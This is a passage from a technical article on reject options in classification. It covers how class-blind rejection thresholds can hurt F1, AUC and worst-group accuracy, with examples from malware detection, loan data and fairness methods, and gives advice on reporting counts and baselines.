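| 10% of each true class | 81 | 9 | 18 | 792 | 97.0% | 85.7% |
| 10% of each predicted class | 79 | 2 | 20 | 799 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Only apps labelled benign | 90 | 2 | 20 | 788 | 97.6% | 89.1% |

A single threshold removes 70% of the malware. Setting a separate threshold for each true class prevents this, but accuracy and F1 return to their original values. In this example, g's scores contain no information about f's mistakes beyond the class of the app, so once each class loses the same share, g does no better than a random head.

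A deployed system can't use those thresholds because the true class is unknown, but it can use a separate threshold for each label that f assigns. Among apps that f labels benign, a high score suggests missed malware, so rejecting the top 89 removes eight of the ten misses. Among apps that f labels malicious, a high score means that f is probably right, and all 11 rejections are true positives. Rejecting 11 more apps labelled benign instead gives the last row, which is the one-sided rule with a fixed number of rejections.

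Choosing the threshold by predicted label can make attacks harder to reject. On Drebin, ICNN gave its highest scores almost entirely to benign apps. To reject 10% of each predicted class with such a head, the designer would have to set a higher threshold for the label "benign" than for "malicious". Disguised malware that f labels benign would then be rejected only if it scored above the higher threshold.

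Small classes also make thresholds less precise. If 100 of 1,000 validation apps are malware, a threshold set to reject 5% of malware has only five examples above it. The true rejection rate would then typically be off by about 45% of the target, compared with 14% for a single threshold across all 1,000 apps, which has 50 examples above it.

*Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) sets several thresholds from labelled data instead of giving every class the same rejection rate. It looks for combinations of thresholds where no alternative rejects more errors without also rejecting more correct predictions. In the table above, the last row and the "one threshold" row tie because both reject eight errors and 92 correct predictions. They differ only under a criterion that distinguishes true positives from true negatives, so a designer who cares about F1 has to include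 such a criterion in the search.

A rejection threshold that ignores the classes can lower AUC, as happened in an experiment on loan data. In the GiveMe dataset, 6.7% of borrowers run into financial distress. Pugnana and Ruggieri used this dataset to compare an ordinary confidence threshold with their own method, AUCross, which rejects a band of scores and sets one edge of the band using only the positive class's scores. As the target coverage fell from 99% to 75%, AUC dropped from 0.861 to 0.738 with the confidence threshold and rose from 0.868 to 0.904 with AUCross.

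A likely reason is that classifiers seldom give members of a rare class a high probability. Many of these members get a probability near 50%, and a confidence threshold rejects such inputs first. AUCross was less accurate on the inputs it accepted, so the choice again depends on what the system is for.

### Evening out accuracy between groups

The same damage can occur in groups other than classes, including groups that nobody thought to check. Jones and colleagues tested rejection based on the classifier's own confidence on five datasets in which some feature usually, but not always, goes with the label. In one dataset of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a tube or other device in the picture. A classifier that relies on the device fails on patients who have fluid but no device, who may not have been treated yet.

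Average accuracy rose with rejection on all five datasets. The group with the lowest starting accuracy fared differently:

- On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, its accuracy fell as the system rejected more.
- On the chest X-rays, bird photographs and online comments, it rose at some rejection rates and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system rejected half of the inputs. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

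Such results were judged against a reference that accepts as many correct and as many wrong predictions as the real system but picks them at random, without regard to group. The worst group did substantially worse under the real system than under this reference.

They also derived a condition for doing at least as well as the reference. It concerns the inputs on which f is almost undecided, since these are rejected first. If f's error rate is 25% in the worst group and 5% elsewhere, almost undecided predictions must be at least five times as concentrated in the worst group as elsewhere. This condition rarely held in simulations.

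The retraining experiment used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. This made accuracy much more uniform across groups before any rejection. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as in the random reference, though small gaps remained on the bird photographs and X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data, which are often missing.

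Equal accuracy on the two classes would not have prevented PAD-SMA's drop in F1. Before rejection, its classifier missed 2.5% of the malware in the Drebin test set and raised a false alarm on 2.4% of the benign apps, so its accuracy was already almost equal. The drop came from g, which group DRO would not change. Group DRO suits a system that rejects by f's own confidence, because retraining f then also changes the rejection score.

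*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the classifier and changes the rejector. Its system, IFAC, first looks for subgroups that the classifier treats differently, such as black women in management whom it predicts to have a low income. For a person in such a subgroup, IFAC compares the prediction with the recorded outcomes of the ten most similar people in a reference group and the ten most similar outside it. It rejects predictions that look fair when the classifier's confidence is low. It rejects predictions that look unfair when confidence is high, and reverses them when confidence is low.

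IFAC was tested on US income data with a random forest classifier and a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary rejection raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, but it lowered the false-negative rate only for white men and raised it for other groups. The gap in this rate between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points. IFAC cut the largest gap to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%. On data about reoffending in Wisconsin, the two methods were equally accurate and IFAC's effect on fairness was smaller.

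The rejected cases come with reasons that a person can check. In one example, the similar white men with high incomes also worked longer hours and had more education, so a reviewer might let the prediction of low income stand. Reversing labels is riskier because it can make a correct prediction wrong, which an ordinary reject option cannot do. Accuracy fell when Lenders and colleagues allowed fewer rejections for unfairness and more reversals.

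### Reporting enough to expose the failure

Whichever repair a designer chooses, the published results should show whether it worked. The most useful addition, and the easiest to make, is the number of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives that remain at each threshold. Readers can use these counts to calculate accuracy, F1, coverage by class and the share of each group removed, without having to reconstruct the counts from rounded percentages.

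The counts should appear alongside a baseline that rejects the same number of inputs at random, but a head can beat this baseline just by rejecting more inputs from a class in which f makes more mistakes. A second baseline, loosely similar to Jones and colleagues' reference, rejects at random within each predicted class.

On Drebin at @10, PAD-SMA's head removed 67 errors, while random rejection would have removed about 23. But f had labeled between 802 and 829 of the rejected apps malicious, and rejecting that many at random from all the apps with this label would have removed nearly 130 false alarms. The head removed at most 67, so it was much worse than chance at finding mistakes among the apps f labeled malicious.

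Confidence intervals help identify which differences are worth explaining. Pugnana and Ruggieri resampled their test sets 1,000 times and reported the spread of each result. On a loan dataset with 1.8% positives, AUC rose from 0.616 to 0.635 as coverage fell from 99% to 75%, but its standard deviation was about 0.02, so the rise could easily be noise. Resampling the test set doesn't capture variation between training runs, so measuring that variation requires training the head more than once.

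An operator may need a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, not just an interval. The procedure in *Learn then Test* (2021) checks candidate thresholds on labelled data. Suppose the limit is 15% and a threshold accepts 500 inputs, of which f gets 55 wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, 55 or fewer errors would occur less than 1% of the time, so the threshold passes. Testing many thresholds requires a stricter standard. The procedure ignores thresholds that accept fewer than 25 inputs because their error estimates would be too unstable. Unlike the quantile rule, it ties the threshold to f's mistakes, but it cannot improve a poor ranking. If the score is uninformative and f's error rate on all inputs is above the limit, no threshold will reliably pass.

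Many papers compress the whole curve into one number, the area under it. This helps when comparing methods across thresholds, but it gives weight to rejection rates that no operator would use. Consider two heads for a classifier with an error rate of 3%:

| Coverage | Error rate with head A | Error rate with head B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Average | 2.0% | 2.0% |

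A company that can review a tenth of its inputs should choose head A, even though the heads have the same average. The curve is also noisiest at the bottom, because few predictions remain there.

The area under an accuracy curve can also hide what happens to one class. PAD-SMA's accuracy on Drebin rises at every step from no rejection to @10, so the area under that part of the curve would favour the head even though F1 falls by almost eleven points. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) set out five requirements for the task fit, interpretability and flexibility of measures that cover many thresholds, and argue that current measures fail to meet them. Even a measure that met all five would need to be reported with the four counts at the threshold the operator means to use.
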